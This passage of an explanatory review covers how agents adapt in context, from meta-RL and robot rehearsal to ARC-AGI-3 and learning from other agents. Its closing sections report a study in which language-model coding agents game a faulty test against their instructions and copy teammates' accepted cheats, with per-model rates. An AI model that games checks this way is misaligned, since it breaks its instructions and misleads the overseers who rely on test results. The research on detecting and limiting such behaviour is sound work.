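More training made context more useful, up to a point. From the smallest to the largest amount of training computation, the accuracy gained from 256 transitions of context grew by 34.5 percentage points on the grid and by 75.7 points in KeyDoor, where the agent also has to collect a key and open a door. But at the largest amounts of computation on the grid, the error in the predicted images rose for unseen pairs of rules while it kept falling for the single rules used in training. Yan and colleagues call this compositional overfitting, in which the models fit the single rules more closely but get worse at combining them.

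Context also helped less with navigation at the largest budget. On the grid, it raised the share of goals reached by 26.6 points, compared with as much as 45.9 points at a medium budget. A planner given the true distances to the goal showed the same decline, so the predictions were at least partly at fault. In KeyDoor, that planner reached nearly every goal at the larger budgets, while the planner that had to estimate the distances reached far fewer. The models therefore predicted well enough there, but the agent misjudged which predicted outcomes brought it closer to the goal.

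## Do agents built on large language models adapt in the same way?

The Adaptive Agent learned to use its experience by training on billions of steps of control tasks. A large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, already has some of this ability before anyone trains it to act. Given a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, it continues with the French. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could do such things after next-word training alone.

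Language models learn to adapt for much the same reason as the robot trained in hundreds of kitchens. Every document is new, so the weights can't already contain its names, formats and rules, and a model predicts better if it picks them up from the earlier text. But this training doesn't reward the model for seeking evidence. Vintix II, which learned from other agents' records, had a similar limitation.

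### Training across several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, tried to fill this gap with a method called LaMer. It applies the idea behind RL² to Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion weights. For each training task the model gets up to three trials. After a failed trial it writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next, and the task restarts from the same state, with the reflection and the record of earlier trials in the model's input. A success ends the episode. (Jiang and colleagues use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.)

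An action at step t of trial n gets credit for

G = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + 0.6·g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + 0.36·g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾

where gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reward from that step to the end of the trial, and the other two terms are the whole returns of later trials, if there are any. A failed first trial that leads to success in the second therefore earns 0.6 of a success. The reflections get credit too, from the reward in the trial that follows.

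The experiments compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores every attempt separately, on Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated shopping site). Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each weight update. Ordinary reinforcement learning ran them independently, while LaMer ran them in eight groups of three. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a group have to run one after another.

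| Agent | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, plain retries | 6.8% → 12.9% | 4.5% → 8.6% | 1.4% → 2.3% |
| Untrained model, retries with reflections | 6.4% → 12.1% | 5.5% → 9.8% | 2.7% → 3.5% |
| Best ordinary RL | 41.6% → 44.1% | 52.0% → 55.1% | 73.4% → 75.2% |
| LaMer | 42.4% → 55.9% | 44.1% → 74.4% | 67.8% → 89.1% |

Each cell gives the success rate on the first trial and then within three trials. (The paper's abstract swaps the gains on MineSweeper and Webshop, which are 19 and 14 points in its results.)

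Asking the untrained model to reflect helped it little more than letting it try again. Ordinary RL raised its scores a great deal, but the resulting agent mostly failed again on tasks it had failed the first time. In two further trials, it solved about 6% of the MineSweeper boards it had initially failed, while LaMer solved 54%. Jiang and colleagues also sampled many attempts at the same task and found that ordinary RL had made the model's behaviour much less varied, leaving it fewer new things to try on a retry, while LaMer kept more of the variety.

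LaMer scores lower than ordinary RL on the first trial of MineSweeper and Webshop, but on MineSweeper it does better on the discounted return across trials, which it is trained to maximize. If success is the only reward, that return averages 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.08, or about 0.60, compared with 0.54 for ordinary RL. Ordinary RL is still the better choice on both tasks when only one attempt is allowed. The results don't show whether LaMer gives up first-trial success to gather information or learned the first trial less well because later trials took up part of its training.

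What the model keeps from earlier trials matters as much as the training objective. LaMer solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles when it was given only the records of earlier trials, fewer than ordinary RL, and 56.4% when it was given only the reflections. The reflection-only version also did best on the other two tasks. Sokoban puzzles are fully visible, so the reflections can't contain hidden facts. They probably help by steering the model away from plans that have already failed, much as crossing off a failed label helps in Ghosh's guessing game.

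Both agents got worse on harder versions of Sokoban and MineSweeper, with more boxes or more mines, but at the hardest settings LaMer stayed ahead by 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home, and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks that involve cooling an object, against 58.1% for ordinary RL, and on 50.2% of those that involve moving two objects, against 36.0%. The new chores were fairly similar to the training chores, which included heating an object and putting it somewhere. LaMer's lead on cooling (22.9 points) was also almost the same as its lead on cleaning (22.3 points), which was in its training. LaMer therefore kept its advantage on new chores, but the experiment doesn't show that it copes any better with novelty itself.

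### Learning the instruction and leaving the weights alone

Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, optimise a piece of text instead of the weights. Their system has two frozen language models. Gemini-3-Flash plays, and after each attempt GPT-5 reads the record and rewrites the player's instructions:

ρₖ₊₁ ~ f_φ(ρₖ, τ₁, …, τₖ)

Here ρₖ is the player's prompt for attempt k, and each τ is the record of one attempt. GPT-5 follows a standing instruction, φ, when it rewrites the prompt. This instruction covers, for example, how to diagnose a failure, and it is the only thing the system learns.

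The outer loop runs a whole session on a training task, then a model criticises φ based on what happened and proposes a new version. The new version replaces the old one only if it has a higher average score on a set of validation tasks, with each task's score rescaled so that easily improved tasks don't dominate. A session's score weights attempt k by k, so later attempts count more. In a session of six attempts, full marks on only the last three give 0.71 (15/21), compared with 0.29 for full marks on only the first three.

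Lou and colleagues trained on three text adventure games and then tested on three others.

| Between attempts | Games used in training | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.195 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5 rewrites the prompt, φ not optimised | 0.215 | 0.286 |
| EvoTest, the best rival method | 0.323 | 0.325 |
| Meta-TTL | 0.396 | 0.414 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because it keeps the two models and the loop the same. On new games, a better standing instruction raised the score from 0.286 to 0.414. Nearly all of Meta-TTL's lead over EvoTest comes from two of the three new games, and the two methods practically tie on the third, Zork 3. The learned instruction also beat the best rival on web navigation and customer service tasks, including kinds of website and a telephone company's service desk that were not used in training, though sometimes by as little as 5%.

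These adventure games are old and well known, so the models have probably read about them, but that knowledge evidently isn't enough to win. On Zork 1, a training game, the player scored 0.114 without learning and 0.150 with Meta-TTL.

Unlike LaMer, Meta-TTL doesn't need access to a model's weights during training, so it also works on models that companies offer only as a service. People can read and check what it learns. But it changes the player only between attempts, so within an attempt the player still has only the ability that its makers gave it.

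### A robot that practises before the test

The same approach has recently moved into robotics, where the usual alternative is a trained policy, a network that learned from recorded demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, give a frozen language model one demonstration of a task and let it rehearse in a simulator. The process has four steps:

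1. A coding agent writes a library of movement skills from the demonstrations of all 50 tasks in the benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0.
2. For each task, the model turns one demonstration into written notes and practises in the demonstrated scene until it succeeds repeatedly.
3. It rehearses in new scenes. After a failure, a reviewer edits a copy of the notes, and the edit stays only if the model then succeeds in that scene.
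4. The notes freeze, and the model faces scenes it has never seen.

An automatic check rejects notes that contain coordinates, so they can describe where on an object to grip but not where the object was.

Fang and colleagues tested agents and trained policies in clean scenes and in scenes with random textures, lighting, table heights and stray objects. The agents rehearsed only in clean scenes. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as the model, they succeeded 83.6% of the time in clean scenes and 83.2% in randomised ones. Across three models, the agents' success rate in randomised scenes was 95% to 101% of their rate in clean scenes. For the trained policies, which learned from 50 clean demonstrations per task, it was at most 65%. The trained policy that did best in clean scenes fell from 81.5% there to 41.8% in randomised ones.

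An experiment on ten of the tasks suggests that rehearsal does not explain this stability. An agent that received only the task instruction, without demonstration or rehearsal, succeeded 68% of the time in both kinds of scene. The system locates objects with depth cameras and moves the arms with a motion planner, neither of which depends much on the appearance of the background, and the language model has seen pictures of objects such as cups in many kinds of light. The trained policies in the comparison had never seen a randomised scene, and Fang and colleagues left out policies that had. Rehearsal did raise the success rate on these tasks, from 68% to 78.5%.

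The notes from simulation worked in 30 of 40 attempts at four tasks on a real two-armed robot of a different make, after an adapter converted the robot-specific settings.

### Why a demonstration alone gave no gain

Fang and colleagues present rehearsal as the answer to a disappointing result in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026). In that study, language models directly controlled a simulated two-armed robot. At each turn the model saw three camera images and stated where the robot's hands should go, and ordinary software carried out the movement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time across the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, more than any of 40 publicly listed trained policies. GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time with the same controls.

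They then tested whether a demonstration would help Astra on 34 tasks with ten layouts each. The demonstration was one example of the same task in a different layout. Astra succeeded in 78 of 340 attempts (22.9%) without a demonstration, 61 (17.9%) when it was given as images and hand positions, and 44 (12.9%) when it was described in text. If the attempts are independent, the drop from 78 to 61 is about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. The drop from 78 to 44 is about 3.4 standard errors and probably isn't.

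Most of the loss came from tasks that Astra could sometimes do unaided. On the tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded with the example in 2 of 150 attempts in the image version and none in the text version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the obstacle was precise movement, which an example doesn't supply, or that Astra copied positions that were right only in the demonstrated layout. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

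As with the experts in Craftax, the example could also add little new information, because Astra's standard prompt already described each task and the stages that earn points.

Fang and colleagues' ten-task experiment is consistent with this. The agent scored 68.0% with the instruction alone, 67.5% when shown the demonstration during the task, and 69.0% when the demonstration was written up as notes without any practice. Practice without a demonstration lowered the score to 56.5%, and two tasks failed completely because the notes never became good enough. The gain appeared only when the agent had both a demonstration to start from and practice to correct it.

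A demonstration can help without practice if the agent looks at the right part of it. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, gave Astra a demonstration video divided into phases, key moments and short clips, and let it open a clip whenever it needed one. In this system Astra calls a trained policy for the delicate grasps. In one attempt, after the gripper closed on top of a coffee pot and failed, Astra opened the clip of the grasp, where the demonstrator takes the pot by its handle, and did the same. On a set of long tasks with objects moved to new places, the success rate was 72% with no video, 66% with the whole video in the input, and 84% with clips on demand. Each of the video results comes from 50 attempts from separate runs, so the gaps are rough estimates. More viewing didn't help when the robot couldn't perform a step. Failed attempts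 averaged 21 clip views and successful ones 4.

*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) returns to direct control, the set-up in which the demonstration had failed. Its system, SimplEvo, has Astra write a short list of stages, without coordinates, from one demonstration. Astra then has up to 15 practice attempts in training scenes, and after each it rewrites a page-limited file of lessons. Both texts stay fixed during the test.

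| Study | How the robot moves | What the agent lacked → what it gained | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | model sets hand positions | no example → one example from another layout | 22.9% → 17.9% or 12.9% |
| Fang and colleagues | model calls skills and a planner | instruction only → demonstration without practice | 68.0% → 67.5% or 69.0% |
| Fang and colleagues | model calls skills and a planner | instruction only → demonstration and practice | 68.0% → 78.5% |
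| Bao and colleagues | model calls a trained policy | no video → clips on demand | 72% → 84% |
| Yao and colleagues | model sets hand positions | stages from a demonstration → the same, plus lessons from practice | 40.8% → 66.1% |

The last row compares the two versions on identical RoboDojo test scenes. Over the full benchmark, SimplEvo reached 69.6%, three times the result that had ranked Astra first two months earlier. Some of that difference comes from a higher reasoning setting, so the matched comparison better measures what the lessons added. SimplEvo scored 52% both in standard scenes and in those with randomised backgrounds, lighting and clutter, though its practice had included some of each.

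Astra wasn't replaying stored movements. In the median attempt, only 11% of the positions it chose while moving came within a centimetre of any position in its notes. The notes also helped other models. After reading them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 23.8% to 53.8% on one set of test scenes, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a lighter model, improved from 0.8% to 13.1%. DeepSeek was held back partly because it often set the gripper to the exact width of the object, and so didn't squeeze. Astra nearly always closes the gripper fully, but its notes don't include this.

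Practice helped even on the eight RoboDojo tasks that have no demonstration. Success rose from 32.5% before the lessons to 77.5% after, on different layouts. This is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding that rehearsal without a demonstration hurts. The eight tasks mostly test whether the robot understood an open-ended request, so they may depend less on an example of the right sequence of steps.

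SimplEvo does all this practice in other scenes before the test begins. Its notes stay fixed during the test at a new kitchen table, so any adjustment it makes there comes from the pretrained model's ability to react to its observations.

### Adjusting to friction over repeated attempts

Some facts can't come from notes written elsewhere, because they differ from object to object. *Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a trained policy that handles such cases without a language model choosing its actions. In one task, the robot has six tries to push a cube into a marked area with unknown friction. If one push falls short and another goes too far, the next should be in between. In other tasks, the policy must fling a cloth of unknown mass and, on a real robot, slide an object so that it stops between two lines.

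Giving the policy a longer history didn't produce this ability, and it hurt performance on standard tasks that need no memory. On those tasks, a policy that saw the last 120 steps did much worse than one that saw 16 or none, because it fitted accidental patterns in its training records. So Gao and colleagues trained one policy with memory and one without, and compared how well each predicted the recorded actions in data held out from training. They labelled memory as needed at moments where it clearly improved the prediction. A small network trained on these labels switches memory on or off as the robot works. Like predictive headroom, this method is meant to detect when the past has something to add, but it measures the effect on actions.

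On tasks that need memory, the resulting policy had a 30.1% higher average success rate than policies with long histories, and it stayed competitive on tasks that don't. During the fourth push of one episode, its memory drew mainly on the second push, which went too far, and the third, which fell short.

### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is designed to test adaptation directly. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a challenge to adapt "on the fly" to new interactive environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they did.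 Exploration therefore counts against the player, as in meta-RL without free practice.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified model scored 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the foundation's results for the year, released on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, though only with a special adapter for its provider's system. The best entry in the separate competition for open systems that run offline scored 72.56%.

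Much of the score depends on what the agent can remember. The July result came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI then roughly tripled the model's score by changing two settings, without changing its weights (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long records so that they still fitted in its input. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol now finished all six. NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by placing it in a larger agent system. Zeng and colleagues used frozen models to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. They reached about 99% on the published games, partly by rerunning games with low scores using a second model and keeping the better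 score.

Better memory of the current game tripled the models' scores, which wouldn't have happened if they had relied on a fixed strategy. So the benchmark does measure adaptation, but it also measures prior knowledge, because a player that expects keys to open doors needs fewer moves to find out that they do. The people who set the standard had such expectations too, and the score can't show whether a player guessed well or learned quickly. High scores on the published games are weaker evidence than scores on the unpublished ones, because developers can study the published games while they build their systems. Sol scored 13.33% on the published games and 7.78% on the unpublished ones.

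One way to separate the two is to make the usual expectations wrong. Zhang and colleagues did this with their robot in eight scenes where Astra had picked up the right object, reversing the directions of the robot's coordinates without explaining the change. Astra still succeeded in four. In one of those four, it wrote that it had mixed up forward and backward, then corrected its movements. When they mirrored the camera images instead, it succeeded in six. Each scene had a single attempt, and the permitted coordinate range in Astra's instructions changed along with the directions, which may have given it a hint.

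## What happens when the agent it learns from is wrong?

Astra could use its camera images to notice that its coordinates were reversed. An agent that takes its cues from another player can also be misled, and the penalties it receives for following that player are evidence of this. DeepMind researchers tested how MEDAL-ADR, which had learned to follow and remember an expert in GoalCycle3D, would respond to such penalties.

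### A partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the frozen agent with an "anti-expert", a scripted bot that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the bot, steering competently around obstacles but entering wrong spheres and taking the penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy. The network receives the agent's last reward as an input, so it had information about the penalties. Shah and colleagues had hoped that the agent would follow the bot to the first wrong sphere, register the penalty, and then explore to find the right order.

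With five spheres, a wrong order can lose a point on every visit after the first. If the correct cycle is A, B, C, D, E, a bot that goes A, C, E, B, D never moves between neighbours in the cycle. An agent that follows it for 20 visits scores 1 − 19 = −18, while one that touches a single sphere and then stands still scores 1.

The agent's competence made the outcome worse. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck in one place, where it did little damage. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for failures in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

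The reward was for visiting the spheres in the right order, but because the training bot never made a mistake about the order, following it earned the same reward in every episode. Training also made penalties misleading. An agent beside a perfect guide is penalised only for departing from the guide's order, so its best response is to follow more closely.

The DeepMind group had already seen this problem in single episodes, described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. In one, the bot led correctly for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong route, and the agent followed it. In another, the bot showed a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. The agent's ability to remember demonstrations therefore also prolongs the effect of bad ones.

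The goal neuron, which responds when the agent enters a sphere, also showed a trace of this. A penalty made its response smaller when the agent was alone, but had no such effect when the expert was present. This fits the idea that the network had learned to disregard penalties while the expert was there, though the evidence is one neuron observed in a few episodes, and nobody altered it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

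This agent may not have been able to respond as hoped. Its training curriculum had kept it from learning to find the order by itself, so it had no better method to switch to. That makes it a less clear example of goal misgeneralisation, because Shah and colleagues' definition requires an agent that could do the intended task with at most a little tuning. However, it could have avoided most of the loss by standing still.

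### Can't the agent just stop following?

The prediction loss used by Ndousse and colleagues doesn't force an agent to copy anyone, so an agent that earns little by following a player can learn to avoid that player while training is still changing its weights. Once the weights are frozen, the agent can stop following a bad guide only if it learned to recognize one during training.

The Goal Cycle agents had some experience with experts that could be wrong, because they learned from reward to tell an expert that was still guessing the order of the goals from one that had found it. MEDAL-ADR's bot had the correct order from the start, so following the bot was never a mistake.

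### What might teach an agent to be selective

The DeepMind group wasn't surprised by the failure and proposed training with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with their own objectives. It didn't test the idea, but a calculation shows why even a few bad partners could help. Suppose that 1% of training partners are always wrong, and that an agent following a good partner still takes a penalty by mistake on 2% of its visits. After one penalty, the chance that the partner is bad rises from 1% to 34%, and after two in a row it is 96%. An agent trained only with good partners starts with that chance at zero, so no number of penalties can raise it.

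Some experiments without partners support the proposal. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a platform game in which an earlier agent had learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. They also tested a gridworld with apples to collect, monsters and shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields long after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which include quiet stretches, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

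Training with flawed experts provides less direct evidence. Novices in Goal Cycle could learn from imperfect experts. Cook and colleagues put errors into their experts' knowledge so that agents would learn that others can be wrong, which helped as long as the errors weren't too frequent. But neither experiment tested whether agents would abandon a guide that was consistently wrong, and in Cook and colleagues' tests, selection or ranking had already identified the best predecessor.

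Tolerating noise is a different skill from handling a demonstrator that is consistently wrong. MEDAL-ADR coped with a fairly noisy bot although it had never trained with one. Random errors vary from lap to lap, so the right order still stands out, whereas the anti-expert clearly demonstrates the wrong order.

Whether practising alone gives an agent something to fall back on depends on what it practises. Solo games kept the Goal Cycle agent able to test tiles. MEDAL-ADR also spent part of each episode without its expert, but it earned reward in those stretches by repeating what the expert had just shown, so this practice strengthened its reliance on the demonstration.

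Independent exploration isn't always enough for language models either. Jha and colleagues forced the agents in their bandit game to explore by themselves. Agents based on Qwen then earned more, but those that could learn from peers still did slightly worse than those that couldn't. Agents based on Ministral also improved, but the solo agents improved more.

Visible signs of success most directly help a learner recognise when another agent is wrong. A Goal Cycle player's colour resets after every penalty, so a player that kept visiting tiles in a wrong order would never stay blue for long. The MEDAL-ADR agent had no such sign, because its laser beams didn't show how well another player was doing. Ndousse and colleagues left the harder case, where the learner has to estimate other players' success, to future work.

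### Partners whose strategy the agent has to work out

By playing with varied partners, an agent can learn to infer what kind of player it has met, at least in a simple game. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Whatever the partner does, defecting earns one point more in the current round, but the partner can respond in later rounds.

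Each agent, a small recurrent network, played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple player defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to infer which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves.

With both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. When the researchers removed the simple players, the agents ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when they kept the simple players but described the partner to the agent at the start of each game, which left it nothing to infer. Agents trained against the simple players alone identified several test opponents within a game and switched to the best reply without any change to their weights.

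This ability made them exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, cooperating just often enough that its partner's best reply was to keep cooperating on unequal terms. For example, an extorter might never cooperate after its partner defects, and cooperate 60% of the time after its partner cooperates. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point in that round and gains an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points in the next. A partner that looks for the best reply will therefore always cooperate, earning 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a round while the extorter earns 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

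In the experiments, the extorter earned about 0.9 with one training algorithm and about 1.25 with the other. If these are averages per round, the victim in the second case earned at most 0.5, because a player can earn more than 1 in a round only at the other's expense.

A fixed policy can do better against such a newcomer. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. The best reply over a long game is to cooperate nearly all the time, so a newcomer that trained successfully against tit-for-tat would learn to cooperate, and both would earn about 1 a round. The newcomer couldn't change tit-for-tat's behaviour to its own advantage, as it could with an agent that looks for the best reply.

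When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, their attempts to shape each other moved both towards cooperation. With one of the algorithms, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. But both players were still updating their weights, and an agent with frozen weights can't respond to an extorter that way. The frozen agent had also trained only with the simple players, so the result doesn't show how easily a newcomer could exploit an agent that had trained with other learners as well.

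### When the bad example is rewarded

An agent that follows the anti-expert loses reward, so it could in principle notice the mistake. A bad example that earns approval is harder to reject. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using coding agents built on language models with fixed weights. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played.

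Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing test inputs or tampering with tests, and required the agent to abort and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

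Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% did in the first round of team play, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record but without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Part of that gap probably comes from differences between the problems, since the teams filled their own records and cheats would have appeared mostly on problems where agents were already more likely to cheat. A later experiment avoided this by planting zero to three accepted cheats in the record.

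| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example raised cheating by 41 to 77 percentage points. Vaid considers two explanations, that the label acts as permission and that the example supplies a method. Both have some support. In a separate experiment, agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, which apparent permission can't explain.

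Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. This 34% is hard to interpret because the experiment had no comparison group, and about a third of agents cheated with an empty record in two of the other experiments. Rejected cheats may still have spread, or the reviewer may have stopped the spread and these agents would have cheated anyway. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence. In those, rejection reduced copying, but a lot of it remained.

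Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and the record had no labels. On the first of two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

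Cheating spreads less reliably than that difference suggests. On the second problem, which made up a third of the experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though their networks also had a planted cheater. If the 44% and 2% include both problems, some of the gap reflects the difference between the problems. Seeing teammates fail also led some agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

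The habit lasted as long as the agent's context did. Given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, agents cheated 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Clearing the context therefore removed most of the effect, but it also removed everything useful in the context.

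### Compared with a policy that ignores everyone

A fixed policy that ignores other players avoids copying their errors but can't use their knowledge. In the five-sphere example, an agent that follows a good partner for 20 visits scores 20, and one that follows the worst possible partner scores −18. If a share w of partners is bad, following everyone averages 20 − 38w. This beats the fixed policy of touching one sphere and stopping, which always scores 1, as long as fewer than half of the partners are bad. An agent that follows but gives up at the first penalty scores 20 with a good partner and 0 with a bad one, so on average it beats the fixed policy as long as fewer than 95% of partners are bad.

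Such a check works only if the penalty measures what the designers want. In Vaid's experiments, the cheat passed the test and the honest solution failed it, so an agent that judged its teammates by their results would have learned to cheat.

Safety checks are also harder for an agent that learns from others. Auditors can avoid rechecking an agent with frozen weights only if its policy ignores other agents. The weights of Vaid's agents never changed, but one model cheated in 9% of cases when the record contained no accepted cheat and in 86% when it contained one. Testing such an agent only by itself will miss this, and Vaid recommends letting models see other agents' graded work during evaluation.

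Agents that learn from others don't necessarily have this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but tested only one model from Anthropic. Vaid also notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments also can't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 would have made good use of a teammate's honest work, because no honest solution could pass the test.
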